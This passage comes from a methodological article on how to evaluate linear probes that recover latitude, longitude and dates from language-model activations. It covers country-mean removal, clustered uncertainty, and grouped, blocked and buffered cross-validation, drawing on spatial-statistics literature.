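Barenholtz tested this by removing country information from the activations. He encoded each place's country as a one-hot vector, fitted a ridge regression on the training places to predict activations from these vectors, and subtracted the predictions from every place's activations. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the activations' variance. He then fitted a new probe to the remainder. With Llama-2-7B, the within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. With Pythia-2.8B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

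These new probes had an overall R² of 0.01 or less, but even a fairly good local probe should score near zero on this measure, because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that 4%, or 0.012 of the total.

To see how a worldwide probe can hide local order, suppose that the countries' average latitudes have a variance of 600 square degrees and that places within each country have a standard deviation of 5°. The total variance is 625, so η² is 0.96. The language model has two relevant activations:

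- The first is the country's average latitude plus random noise, different for each place, with a standard deviation of 9°.
- The second is the place's exact distance north or south of its country's average.

The best worldwide probe gives the second activation a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 600/(600 + 81) = 0.88, because nothing else indicates the country. Its R² is 0.89, close to Llama-2-7B's. But the noise in the first activation enters every prediction, so the within-country correlation is only 0.53, even though the second activation contains the local position without error. After subtracting each country's mean from the activations, the first is pure noise. A new probe would give it no weight, and the correlation would rise to 1.

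Something similar may explain the rise in Barenholtz's results. Directions that misorder places within countries can still lower a worldwide probe's overall error if they help to place whole countries. For historical figures, removing the century raised Llama-2-7B's correlation only from 0.12 to 0.13. This is consistent with the same directions encoding both the century and the position within it, although the narrow range makes this hard to test.

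#### Fitting to group-centred targets

Barenholtz's new probes still had worldwide latitude and longitude as their targets, and almost none of that variation was predictable any more. When cross-validation chooses the ridge penalty on such a target, differences between countries act as noise and may lead to a penalty that is wrong for local order. A more direct test removes the group means from the targets as well:

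$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{g,i}\Big[(y_{gi}-\bar{y}_g)-(a_{gi}-\bar{a}_g)^{T}w\Big]^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

Here $a_{gi}$ is the entity's list of activations, and the means come from the training entities. The researcher also chooses λ by the probe's error on the centred targets, then reports $r_w$ on the test set. Without the penalty, this would be the same as fitting all countries together with a separate intercept for each. Identifying countries doesn't reduce the probe's error, so all its weights can be used to predict order within them.

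A high score would show that one set of weights can order places within many countries. It wouldn't prove that the model has a common north–south direction, because the probe can learn that Breton features mean "north of the French average" and Sicilian ones "south of the Italian average". This is the leakage described in the previous section, with regions in place of countries. Ruling it out requires testing the order in countries left out of the probe's training data.

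Barenholtz tested how much of the local order overlaps with ordinary word associations. After removing country information, he also removed everything in the remaining activations that fixed word vectors could linearly predict. Llama-2-7B's correlations fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when he instead removed random directions with the same variance. So part of the local order overlaps with word associations, but most of it remains without them. For historical figures, the correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03, which leaves very little order beyond those associations.

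### Uncertainty when entities share errors

Like R², these scores need confidence intervals that allow for errors shared within a country. If a probe puts Mongolia too far west, most Mongolian places will be wrong in the same direction, so testing a fiftieth one adds little information about how well the probe works in general.

For groups of *m* entities whose errors have a correlation of ρ within the group, the variance of an average error is larger than it would be for independent entities by the design effect

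$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Barenholtz's main comparison has 6,690 test places and 273 country labels. If the places were split evenly, each country would have 24.5. With an assumed error correlation of 0.3 within countries, the design effect is 1 + 23.5 × 0.3 = 8.05. The test set then carries about as much information as 830 independent places, and standard errors are 2.8 times as large as the usual formula gives. Adding more places from the same countries would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent places cannot exceed 273/0.3 = 910.

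The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations among students in the same group are between 0 and 0.20. But MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) emphasise in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that even a small correlation matters when groups are large. With ρ at 0.05, the 6,690 places would still provide only as much information as about 3,100 independent ones.

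Real countries also differ greatly in size, which makes matters worse. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version of the design effect for unequal groups:

$$1 + \left[(CV^2+1)\,\bar{m} - 1\right]\rho$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average group size and *CV* is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. If *CV* were 2, with ρ at 0.3 again, the design effect would be about 37 and the test set would be worth roughly 180 independent places. A few countries with very many places would then largely determine the result.

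#### Resampling whole groups

For a score that is a simple average, there is no need to assume a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error that estimates the shared variation from the data:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{gi}-\bar{s})(s_{gj}-\bar{s})}$$

where *SE* is the ordinary standard error, $s_{gi}$ is the score on item *i* of group *g*, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. Miller applied it to tests of Anthropic's language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one, so the correction can't be guessed from the format of the data.

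R², median errors and within-group correlations are not simple averages, so their intervals are easier to compute by resampling. The researcher draws 273 countries at random with replacement, takes all the test places in each country drawn, and recomputes the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two probes, the researcher should compute both scores on each resample and keep the difference, because a country that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other.

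Barenholtz used this method to compute the interval for Pythia-2.8B against the Wikipedia2Vec vectors. Llama-2-7B's R² on places was 0.11 higher than that of the same vectors, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.24. Llama-2-7B's lead is secure, but the interval's long upper side suggests that the size of the lead is uncertain and depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. On historical figures, the difference was 0.01, and resampling centuries gave an interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

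The group to resample depends on what the entities share. When Garg computed intervals for his spelling predictor, he resampled whole building complexes for New York City and whole creators for artworks. The artworks interval was by far the widest of the six. Garg mentions no grouping for the other datasets. If he resampled world places one at a time, their narrow interval does not account for errors shared within a country.

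Resampling countries has limits too. When Barenholtz resampled after removing group information, he kept the fitted probes fixed, so those intervals don't include the variation from training on different places. The method also assumes that errors are independent between groups, as MacKinnon and colleagues point out for cluster methods in general. This assumption is doubtful for neighbouring countries that share a language, and more doubtful for adjacent centuries. Barenholtz had only 29 centuries to resample, and the early ones contain few people, so the intervals for historical figures are rougher than those for places.

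## Building grouped and blocked splits

Information about a country can leak into a probe's training or tuning even when the country is left out of the training set. The country's name may appear in other entities' names, a training town may lie just across the border, and the country's places may have influenced the choice of layer. The steps below address these problems in that order because the groups restrict the choice of blocks, and the blocks determine how to tune the probe.

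### Step 1: Keep related entities together

The first step is to look for links between entities that are stronger than being near each other, such as duplicate records or a shared creator. Under a random split with 80% of entities in training, a test entity with one duplicate has an 80% chance that the duplicate is in the training set. A test song whose artist has nine other songs in the data will almost certainly have at least one of them in the training set.

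A grouped split prevents this. Gurnee and Tegmark could easily group New York City places by complex and artworks by creator, because the data already contained both labels. For US places, they removed repeated city and county names (31 counties are called Washington), unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest with that name. They built part of the US dataset from the world dataset, so anyone who trains a probe on one and tests it on the other needs to remove the overlap.

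Grouping is harder when an entity belongs to two groups. A duet links the catalogues of both singers, and a chain of duets can link hundreds of artists into one group too large to hold out. The alternative is to drop entities whose groups fall on both sides of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of related words, such as "body" and "leg". It divides the words' dictionary forms between training and test, removes every pair with one word on each side, and repeats this for each fold. This can remove many pairs. If 20% of words go to the test side and pairs form at random, 32% of pairs are removed and only 4% are left for testing.

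State and borough names in the strings need a different solution. Keeping every name that begins with "Iowa's" on one side of the split effectively holds out much of Iowa, so it's simpler to make whole states the blocks in step 2.

One can check the groups by fitting a predictor that uses only the text of the names. Garg's spelling predictor still scored 0.33 on New York City even with the complexes kept together, so the complex is probably too narrow a group for that dataset. Garg also gives an example of a split that works, for probes that classify statements as true or false. On two datasets of number comparisons, a text-only predictor was right at least 97% of the time when trained and tested on the same dataset. When he trained it on both and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is chance. The published probes still reached 97%,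 so wording shared between the datasets can't explain their success.

### Step 2: Choose the blocks

A block is a region or period that the researcher leaves out whole. There are four common ways to divide a map.

| Blocks | Size and balance | Number of folds | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries or states | Very uneven | One per unit, up to about 200 for countries | Close neighbours across the border stay in training |
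| Grid cells | Equal areas, uneven numbers of entities | Depends on cell width | Lines cut through cities and countries |
| Clusters of coordinates | Compact, but sometimes uneven | Chosen in advance | Boundaries ignore countries and can change between runs |
| Continents or other large regions | Large and uneven | About five | Some coordinates disappear from training altogether |

Each block should be at least as large as the groups whose features might explain the score. If a held-out block covers only the western half of France, the probe can learn from the eastern half where to put places with French features. This favours splitting a worldwide dataset by country. It also favours splitting US places by state, because Modell found that many of the location features in Llama-2-7B's activations were concentrated on single states.

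Country labels need cleaning first. Barenholtz's test places have 273 country labels, but there are fewer than 200 sovereign states, so some labels must refer to territories, former states or variant names. If one label were "England" and another "United Kingdom", holding out only one would leave nearby places in the training set. A label can also cover distant territory, as "France" does if it includes Réunion in the Indian Ocean.

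Grid cells suit quantities that vary locally. *CartoVec* (Gursoy, 2026) tested a model that turns coordinates into a description of the surroundings, using targets such as Airbnb prices and crime counts. It divided 0.05° tiles, roughly 5.5 by 4 kilometres in the north-eastern United States, among five folds. Such tiles would be far too small for testing whether a language model encodes only which state a place is in. On a world map, cells should have equal areas, since those measured in degrees get narrower towards the poles.

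Clustering the coordinates usually gives more sensible boundaries than a grid, according to Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*. Clusters also tend to be rounder than grid cells, which leaves fewer entities at the edge. Many clustering methods start from random points, so repeating the split with new clusters shows how much the score depends on where the boundaries fall. For places around the world, it's best to cluster three-dimensional coordinates so that the 180° meridian doesn't separate Fiji from Samoa.

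Barenholtz used five continents as blocks, ranging from 2,406 places (Africa) to 9,953 (the Americas). Leaving out the Americas removes 31% of the data and nearly all longitudes west of the Atlantic, so the probe must predict longitudes almost absent from its training data. He assigned places to continents by country, which puts all of Russia in one block. Whether that block is Europe or Asia, some Russian places are grouped with distant parts of Russia and separated from much nearer places abroad.

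Holding out some 200 countries one at a time is computationally practical with ridge regression, because the fit requires only the sums $A^TA$ and $A^TY$. For each fold, the researcher can subtract the held-out entities' contribution from the totals, adjust the means and solve again.

Counting the training and test entities in every fold before fitting the probe shows which blocks are too small or too large. A test block with five places gives an unreliable score on its own and may need merging with a neighbour. Holding out a block with a third of the data weakens the probe simply by shrinking its training set.

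### Step 3: Add a buffer

Strasbourg lies across the Rhine from the German town of Kehl, so holding out France for testing puts Strasbourg in the test set but leaves Kehl in the training set. A buffer around the test region removes such nearby towns from training.

Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, give a general procedure. For each test fold $V$, exclude from training

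$$H = \{\, j : d(j,k) \le r \ \text{for at least one } k \in V \,\}$$

where *d* is the distance between two entities and *r* is the buffer's radius. This set includes the test entities themselves, whose distance from themselves is zero. Then fit the model on everything outside *H* and predict the test fold. If *r* is zero, this is ordinary cross-validation. If each fold contains one entity, it is leave-one-out with an exclusion zone around the test entity.

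Pohjankukka and colleagues tested cross-validation with a buffer on three Finnish datasets about soil permeability and the damage done by forest harvesters. Ordinary cross-validation gave estimates up to 40% more optimistic than the buffered version. A buffer also leaves less training data, which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to distance, so they repeated the test after removing the same number of training points at random. The random removal had a negligible effect in their data. Probes need this control more because they have thousands of weights per coordinate.

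With only a few folds, the exclusion zones can merge and remove most of the training set. Pohjankukka and colleagues therefore prefer one test point per fold if there is enough computing time. Not every point has to be tested. In *Graphical outputs and Spatial Cross-validation for the R-INLA package using INLAutils*, Lucas, Python and Redding (2020) let the user choose how many to test, and their example uses 20 of 155 soil samples. Following a 2014 paper by Le Rest and colleagues, they also advise keeping the radius below a quarter of the study area's extent. For world places that limit is about 5,000 km, which is too loose to be useful.

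Leave-one-out with an exclusion zone is a particular problem when probing language models, because the zone may not cover the whole country. A 500 km zone around Limoges, in central France, leaves Strasbourg and Nice in the training set. The probe can still learn from them where places with French features are, so it's safer to leave out the whole country and add a buffer around it.

#### Block and buffer choices in simulation

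Mahoney and colleagues compared these methods on 100 simulated landscapes of 50 by 50 cells. The same rules linked the predictors to the target in every landscape, but the spatial patterns differed. They trained a random forest on each landscape and tested it on the other 99, which gave an average root-mean-square error of 0.715. A good method should estimate this error from a single landscape. They counted an estimate as successful if it fell within the middle 90% of the true errors.

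| Method | Average estimated error | Successful estimates, all settings | Successful estimates, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.440 | 2% | 2% |
| Leave-one-out with a buffer | 0.429 | 1% | 7% |
| Grid blocks | 0.664 | 28% | 61% |
| Discs around each point | 0.641 | 32% | 60% |
| Clusters | 0.743 | 37% | 60% |

The best settings were nine blocks with a buffer 24% as wide as the landscape for grid blocks, and ten clusters with a buffer 15% as wide for clusters. Dividing the landscape into only two blocks or clusters made the error estimates too high. Combining the blocks into fewer folds also generally raised the estimates, probably because neighbouring blocks in the same fold are further from the training data. Even with the best settings, about four in ten estimates fell outside the target range, so a score from a single blocked split is only a rough estimate.

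The poor result for leave-one-out is suspicious because its average error is slightly lower than that of random folds, even though it removes nearby training data and random folds don't. Mahoney and colleagues describe cross-validation as averaging a metric over folds. Each leave-one-out fold contains one point, and the root-mean-square error of one point is its absolute error. If they averaged over folds here, the result is a mean absolute error, which is about 20% smaller than the root-mean-square error when errors are normally distributed. Correcting for this would raise the estimate at the widest buffer from 0.52 to about 0.66, which is probably inside the target range. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against leave-one-out, though it is still good evidence for adding buffers to blocks.

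In the best settings, the centre of the test area was 25% to 41% of the landscape's width away from the training data, and the target was autocorrelated over about 25% of that width. The target's autocorrelation range can't be used to set this distance for a latitude probe, because latitude is autocorrelated at every distance. The range has to come from the activations instead. The simulated points were also evenly spaced, unlike towns. Mahoney and colleagues note that meaningful groups defined by people may work better than automatic ones.

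After adding the buffer, you can check it by calculating each test entity's distance to its nearest training entity. Any distance below *r* means there is a mistake in the code or the coordinates. Often, the code has measured distances in degrees.

### Step 4: Leave gaps in time

For dates, the blocks should be continuous periods, because holding out scattered years would leave many contemporaries of each test person in the training set. Barenholtz cut the death years into five blocks of nearly equal size, including one from 1386 to 1599. He describes no gap between training and test periods, so when that block is tested, people who died in 1385 are in the training set. A gap of 50 years on each side would remove about 3,300 of the 29,158 people in training. People who died 50 years apart can still have been alive at the same time, so a gap closer to a lifetime would separate the two sets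 more fully.

Artworks need both a gap and the grouping from step 1. Stephen King, for example, has published novels in every decade from the 1970s on, so a test on the 1980s has to exclude his other books from training as well. A researcher can do this by also excluding every other work by any creator who appears in the test block.

Holding out a middle period tests interpolation, because the training data includes earlier and later dates. Holding out the first or last period tests extrapolation, because the probe must predict dates outside its training range. Papers should report the two results separately. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one century, decade or year at a time and averaged over the blocks. Only two of the 30 centuries are at the ends, so their average for historical figures mostly measures interpolation.

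A probe can seem to interpolate well when it is only predicting the training mean. Suppose that five equally large periods are centred on 1100, 1300, 1500, 1700 and 1900, and that the activations encode only the period, with no order. If the researcher leaves out the middle period, the probe predicts the training mean of 1500, which is exactly that period's centre. If the researcher leaves out the first, the probe predicts 1600, which is 500 years too late. Researchers can detect this by comparing the probe's error in each block with the error from always guessing the training mean. If the probe doesn't beat that guess in the middle block, its result there isn't evidence that the activations encode a timeline, even if the error is small.

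Spatial splits have the same problem. Among the US places, leaving out Kansas tests interpolation in both latitude and longitude, while leaving out Maine mostly tests extrapolation in longitude, because most of Maine lies further east than any other state in the dataset.

### Step 5: Tune inside the training blocks

The ridge penalty, the layer, the scaling of the activations and any principal components should be determined using only the training blocks. Principal components don't use the true coordinates, but they depend on how the activations vary, so including the test block's activations would still affect the probe.

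Leave-one-out cross-validation inside the training set keeps the test block out, but tends to choose too weak a penalty. The reason follows from a formula in Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Along each principal component of the activations, ridge regression gives the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the activations along that component and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of those activations, and *n* is the number of training entities. If the component is really unrelated to the target, and the entities are independent, the covariance still has a typical size of $\sigma_v\sigma_y/\sqrt{n}$ by chance, where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the target.

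Places are not independent. Suppose that all places in a country have the same activation along this component and nearly the same latitude. The covariance is then an average over *G* countries instead of *n* places, and its typical size rises to $\sigma_v\sigma_y/\sqrt{G}$. With almost no penalty, the component appears to explain about 1/*G* of the variance in latitude. It still appears to do so when leave-one-out removes a French town, because the other French towns have the same activation and nearly the same latitude. For a town in a country missing from training, the same weight adds an error of about the same size.

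With 20 such components and 200 equally large countries, R² rises by about 0.10 on towns left out one at a time and falls by about 0.10 on new countries. A stronger penalty would reduce both effects. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out therefore leads to a weaker penalty than choosing it by testing on new countries.

To tune the probe for new blocks, the researcher needs a second round of blocking:

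1. Set aside one outer block and its buffer.
2. Leave out each remaining block in turn, with its own buffer, and score every combination of penalty and layer on it.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest total error.
4. Refit the probe on all the remaining blocks and score it once on the outer block.

The penalty acts through λ/*n*, so the same λ has a weaker effect in a larger training set. If the fits in the second step use three quarters of the entities available in the fourth, λ should be a third larger in the final fit. Gursoy uses a simpler version of this procedure, reserving whole tiles of the training data for validation.

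Barenholtz could not choose the layer for the continent and period tests in the usual way, because the published training set contains every continent and every period. He fixed it in advance at layer 19, which is 60% of the model's depth and matches the 2023 paper. Validation on the ordinary split had selected layer 24 for Llama-2-7B. He fitted the principal components and the penalty on training entities only. He chose the penalty by leaving out one entity at a time from the remaining continents, and Gurnee and Tegmark also used leave-one-out in all their experiments. Both studies may therefore understate how well a probe would do if it were tuned by holding out whole blocks, and neither reports how much difference this makes.

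Emneby and colleagues found a related problem with weak penalties. In Llama-2-7B, an unpenalized probe fitted people's birth years more closely than a ridge probe with λ = 10,000. They then swapped the activations along each probe's direction between pairs of people. Swapping along the unpenalized probe's direction did not bring the model's answers any closer to the other person's birth decade, while swapping along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the squared error. They recommend choosing λ by this kind of intervention, but their aim is to find directions that the model uses, and the best λ for that may not be the best for predicting a new country.

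If the chosen λ is at the edge of the range tried, the range was too narrow. Leave-one-out is also a useful comparison. If it gives a much smaller λ than the blocked procedure, the probe was probably relying on neighbours.

### Step 6: Combine the folds

Researchers should fix the method for combining folds before looking at the results, because it can change the score considerably. For R², it is usually best to pool the predictions and also report the errors for each block. Discs drawn around test points can overlap, so an entity in a crowded area may be tested many times. Averaging each entity's squared errors before combining errors across entities prevents crowded areas from dominating the score.

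The comparison with a random split should also use the same test entities. Gurnee and Tegmark appear to compare the error on a whole held-out block with the error on only those members of the block that were in the ordinary test set. This matters little with large blocks, but with small ones the difference in error could partly reflect which entities were tested.

#### Twelve cities in four countries

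In this example, each country is a block and the buffer is 100 km. The numbers are latitudes rounded to whole degrees.

- **France:** Paris 49, Lyon 46, Strasbourg 49
- **Germany:** Berlin 53, Hamburg 54, Karlsruhe 49
- **Spain:** Madrid 40, Seville 37, Valencia 39
- **Italy:** Rome 42, Milan 45, Naples 41

Strasbourg and Karlsruhe, about 68 km apart, are the only two cities in different countries within 100 km of each other, so the buffer affects only two folds.

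| Test country | Removed by the buffer | Training cities | Training mean | Squared error of guessing that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Karlsruhe | 8 | 43.9° | 57 |
| Germany | Strasbourg | 8 | 42.4° | 292 |
| Spain | None | 9 | 47.6° | 242 |
| Italy | None | 9 | 46.2° | 47 |

Every city is tested exactly once, including the two that the buffer removes from another fold's training set. If the cities were instead split at random into four folds of three, a test city would have at least one city from its own country in training 98% of the time.

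The researcher chooses λ for the French fold by leaving out Germany, Spain and Italy in turn. Karlsruhe is excluded throughout, so the German validation block contains only Berlin and Hamburg.

Guessing the training means gives a total squared error of 637. The squared deviations of all twelve latitudes from their overall mean of 45.3° add up to 343. The usual formula therefore gives this uninformed guess a pooled R² of 1 − 637/343 = −0.86. A probe with a total squared error of 343 would score 0 on that formula but 1 − 343/637 = 0.46 when measured against the training means.

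### Splits in recent probing papers

Few recent papers on the 2023 datasets follow all these steps. Garg reuses the released splits, so his spelling scores cover only familiar regions and periods. Barenholtz adds blocks for continents and periods but does not describe buffers.

Modell uses 29,503 artworks and 17,381 US places, half for training and half for testing, and describes no grouping or blocking. If he divided the artworks at random, a test artwork whose creator has nine other works in the data has a 99.8% chance of sharing its creator with at least one training artwork. His method also assumes that an artwork's date is independent of everything else its activations encode. This is doubtful, because most creators are active for only part of the 70 years covered, so a creator's name gives information about the date. The R² values for his time features could therefore be too high. This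 problem is less likely to affect his steering results, which measure changes in the years that the model writes.

Emneby and colleagues fitted and evaluated their probes on the same 8,000 people, with no test set. This is defensible for their purpose, comparing the effects of interventions, but the prediction errors don't measure how accurate the probes would be on new people. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 people, an unpenalized probe can fit about half the variance in birth years even if the activations contain no information about them.

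## How far test entities should lie from training entities

Spatial statisticians disagree about how to choose a buffer's radius, and about whether to use a buffer at all. Their debate concerns maps of forests, soils and species, made by models that predict a quantity at unvisited locations from climate and satellite data. The choice makes a large difference to the measured accuracy. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil worms that had an R² of 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones, and a map of leaf area whose R² fell from 0.62 to 0.30.

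### The case for independent test data

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, argue that test data should be independent of training data. They worry most about models that use a predictor with no causal link to the target, just because the two vary similarly across the map. In one of their examples, a lizard has spread gradually through a chain of islands, so neighbouring islands have similar populations. Neighbouring islands also have similar climates, so a model can predict the lizard from climate even if climate has no effect on it. The model will pass a test on data held out at random from those islands, but may fail completely on other islands.

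A similar effect appeared in satellite tracking data from 43 elk in Alberta. A model of the elk's preferred habitat looked outstanding when every animal contributed positions to all five folds. It performed notably worse and much less consistently when each animal's positions were kept together in one fold. Separating the animals' home ranges as well made no further difference, so grouping by animal was enough.

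Roberts and colleagues also introduced the simulated landscapes that Mahoney and colleagues later extended. In the original simulations, random folds gave error estimates that were too low, while blocks and buffered leave-one-out gave much more accurate ones. A buffer was wide enough if it matched the autocorrelation range of the model's errors, but blocks had to be substantially larger than that range. Other researchers base the distance on the autocorrelation of the predictors or of the target, and Mahoney and colleagues say the choice is debated.

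Roberts and colleagues also warn that blocking can overstate the error for anyone who only needs predictions within the sampled range. Leaving out the north of a continent, for example, can remove all the cold climates from training. They accept that random folds may be fair if the model will only predict for the same places, periods and groups, but they require blocks when it will predict for new ones or be used to identify causal predictors.

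### The case against blocking

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, treat the accuracy of a finished map as a fixed quantity, the root-mean-square error over all its cells. The best way to estimate it is with a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, nonzero chance of becoming a test location. Some test locations will lie next to training locations, as many of the map's cells do. Autocorrelation doesn't bias the estimate, because the random draw makes the sample representative whatever the spatial pattern.

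When a new sample is too expensive, researchers use cross-validation instead. Wadoux and colleagues compared ways of estimating a model's error on a part of the Amazon measuring 928 by 1,642 km, using an existing map of forest biomass as the truth. They drew training sets of 500 cells on a regular grid, at random or in clusters, repeated this 500 times, and fitted random forests. A separate random test sample gave unbiased error estimates in every case. Cross-validation with random folds was nearly unbiased for regular and random training sets but underestimated the error for clustered ones. Spatial folds overestimated the error, and leave-one-out with a 350 km exclusion zone severely overestimated it in every case.

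The distances explain much of this. With 500 randomly placed training cells, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest training cell, whereas the exclusion zone kept every test cell at least 350 km from the training data. A zone of that size around a central test point also covers a quarter of the study area. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to move test points away from training points without forcing the model to extrapolate.

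The two sides' simulations contradict each other less than the title of the 2021 paper suggests, because they defined the true error differently. Roberts and colleagues, and later Mahoney and colleagues, used the error on landscapes that the model had never seen, whereas Wadoux and colleagues used the error over the area that the training points came from. In each case, the methods that did best placed test points about as far from the training points as the locations used to define the true error.

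Mahoney and colleagues still disagree with Wadoux and colleagues about whether a model has a quality separate from its accuracy over a particular area. Mahoney and colleagues reply that evaluating a model differs from evaluating a map. Wadoux and colleagues had already objected that studies claiming to validate a model never define what that means, and then report the accuracy of a map. This complaint is fair, and it also applies to probing papers that report an R² without saying what it is meant to show.

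### Matching the split to the intended use

If the area to be mapped is known, cross-validation can keep test points as far from the training data as the locations where the model will be used are. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave‐One‐Out Cross‐Validation for map validation*. In their simulations, plain leave-one-out was reliable for filling gaps between randomly placed samples, and buffered leave-one-out was reliable for predicting new areas. The distance-matched version was reliable in every scenario they tried.

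Leave-one-out is slow for most models. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the idea to a small number of folds, which cut the computing time for 4,000 clustered points from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. Their algorithm uses three distributions of distance:

- $G_{\text{train}}(r)$ is the share of training points that have another training point within distance *r*.
- $G_{\text{use}}(r)$ is the share of locations to be predicted that have a training point within *r*.
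- $G_{\text{cv}}(r)$ is the share of test points that have a training point within *r* once their own fold has been left out.

A good split makes $G_{\text{cv}}$ resemble $G_{\text{use}}$. The Wasserstein statistic measures the mismatch as the area between the two curves:

$$W = \int_0^\infty \left|G_{\text{cv}}(r) - G_{\text{use}}(r)\right|\,dr$$

If there are as many test points as prediction locations, *W* is the average absolute difference between the two lists of distances, paired in sorted order. Suppose that four prediction locations lie 10, 30, 50 and 70 km from their nearest training points. Random folds produce test distances of 5, 5, 10 and 20 km, so *W* is (5 + 25 + 40 + 50)/4 = 30 km. Large blocks produce 60, 90, 120 and 150 km, so *W* is 65 km. A split that produces 10, 25, 50 and 80 km has a *W* of 3.75 km.

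The algorithm searches for such a split as follows:

1. Compare $G_{\text{train}}$ with $G_{\text{use}}$ in a statistical test. If the training points are not significantly more clustered than the locations to be predicted require, use random folds and stop.
2. Otherwise, group the training points by their coordinates into *q* clusters. Try about 100 values of *q*, from the number of folds up to the number of training points.
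3. For each *q*, merge the clusters into the required number of folds, assigning neighbouring clusters to different folds.
4. Calculate *W* for every candidate split and keep the one with the lowest value.

A few large clusters give long test distances, and many small ones give distances close to those of leave-one-out.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this with a simulated quantity across Spain and Portugal, using 100 training points in five spatial patterns. The error estimates were reliable for all five. Across the candidate splits, *W* explained at least 60% of the variation in how far an estimate was from the truth. On a biomass map of Europe, it explained only 28%. The matched folds were also too optimistic there when the training points were strongly clustered. The researchers suggest that differences in the predictors may matter as well as distance. A worldwide list of places is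 more like the European case, so distance in kilometres alone probably doesn't fully measure how hard a test place is for a probe.

### When the whole area is new

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon experiment with more kinds of training data, using four sampling designs. They spread training points at random, biased them so that some areas had none, clustered them, or placed them so that the model had to extrapolate to a new region. For each design they fitted random forests on the same 28 predictors, repeated the process 100 times, and compared each method's estimated error with the true error over the whole area.

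Matched folds gave reliable estimates for the random, biased and clustered designs. Random folds tended to be too optimistic unless the training points were spread at random, and blocks were too pessimistic when the points were spread at random or nearly so. In the extrapolation design, even blocks and matched folds were too optimistic, because the new region contained conditions that no division of the sampled region could reproduce.

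Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend restricting both the predictions and the accuracy estimate to the "area of applicability". This is the set of locations whose predictors differ from the training data by no more than a threshold taken from cross-validation. The estimates were closer to the true error within this area.

Much of the support for matching comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Hanna Meyer is an author of all three papers on it. R-bloggers' *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (2026) describes another paper that advises matching validation to the intended use, and its eleven authors include Meyer, Linnenbrink and Nowosad. Still, the failure in the extrapolation design is more convincing because it counts against their own method. It suggests that holding out countries from the 2023 world places could still overstate how well a probe would locate places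 that English Wikipedia hardly covers.

### From maps to probes

When a probe is meant to fill in missing coordinates in a database, distance matching applies directly because the towns without coordinates are the locations to be predicted. If most of these towns are in poorly covered countries, a random split of the towns with known coordinates will overestimate the probe's accuracy on them.

The argument of Wadoux and colleagues also supports random splits for claims about the places on the 2023 list. If the test places are a random sample of that list, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error on the list's other places that the probe has not seen, even if some training places are nearby. The estimate doesn't extend to all the world's places, because a village without an English Wikipedia article could not be on the list.

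But most researchers who fit probes already know where the places are. They want to learn what the language model represents, so there is no area to predict and no distribution of distances to match. The 2026 paper says only that modelling for explanation probably needs tests that force extrapolation, such as holding out blocks of geographical space or predictor space. The simulation doesn't test this, but Roberts and colleagues had already given a good reason for it: holding out blocks can expose predictors that only happen to vary with the target.

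The analogy with causal predictors is imperfect, since activations don't cause a town's latitude. For a probe, the corresponding question is whether the same relationship between activations and coordinates holds everywhere. When the training data include Brittany, a feature for Brittany predicts the latitude of its towns as reliably as a general north–south direction does. Testing on Brittany after removing it from the training data separates the two, so the test needs the extrapolation that Wadoux and colleagues consider a defect. Their objection still limits how to report the result, because the error on held-out countries is not an estimate of the probe's error on ordinary places.

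### Two explanations for a low block score

A probe may do badly on held-out regions because the model has only separate regional features and no shared coordinate system. In that case, training the probe on more places outside those regions would not help.

But a low score can also occur when the activations contain shared coordinates but the training data wasn't varied enough for the probe to isolate them. Suppose one activation equals a place's latitude, and another reflects how cold the place is, expressed as the latitude where that climate is typical. In a training set of lowland places in the northern hemisphere, the two are nearly equal. The ridge penalty then favours a weight of about 0.5 on each over a weight of 1 on latitude alone, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0².

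Now the researcher tests the probe on mountain towns near the equator, whose climate is typical of 40° north. For a town at latitude 0°, the probe predicts 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 40 = 20°, which is 20° too far north, even though one of the activations contained the correct latitude. Including a few cold places near the equator in the training data would have shifted the weight towards that activation.

Some further checks can help to separate these explanations:

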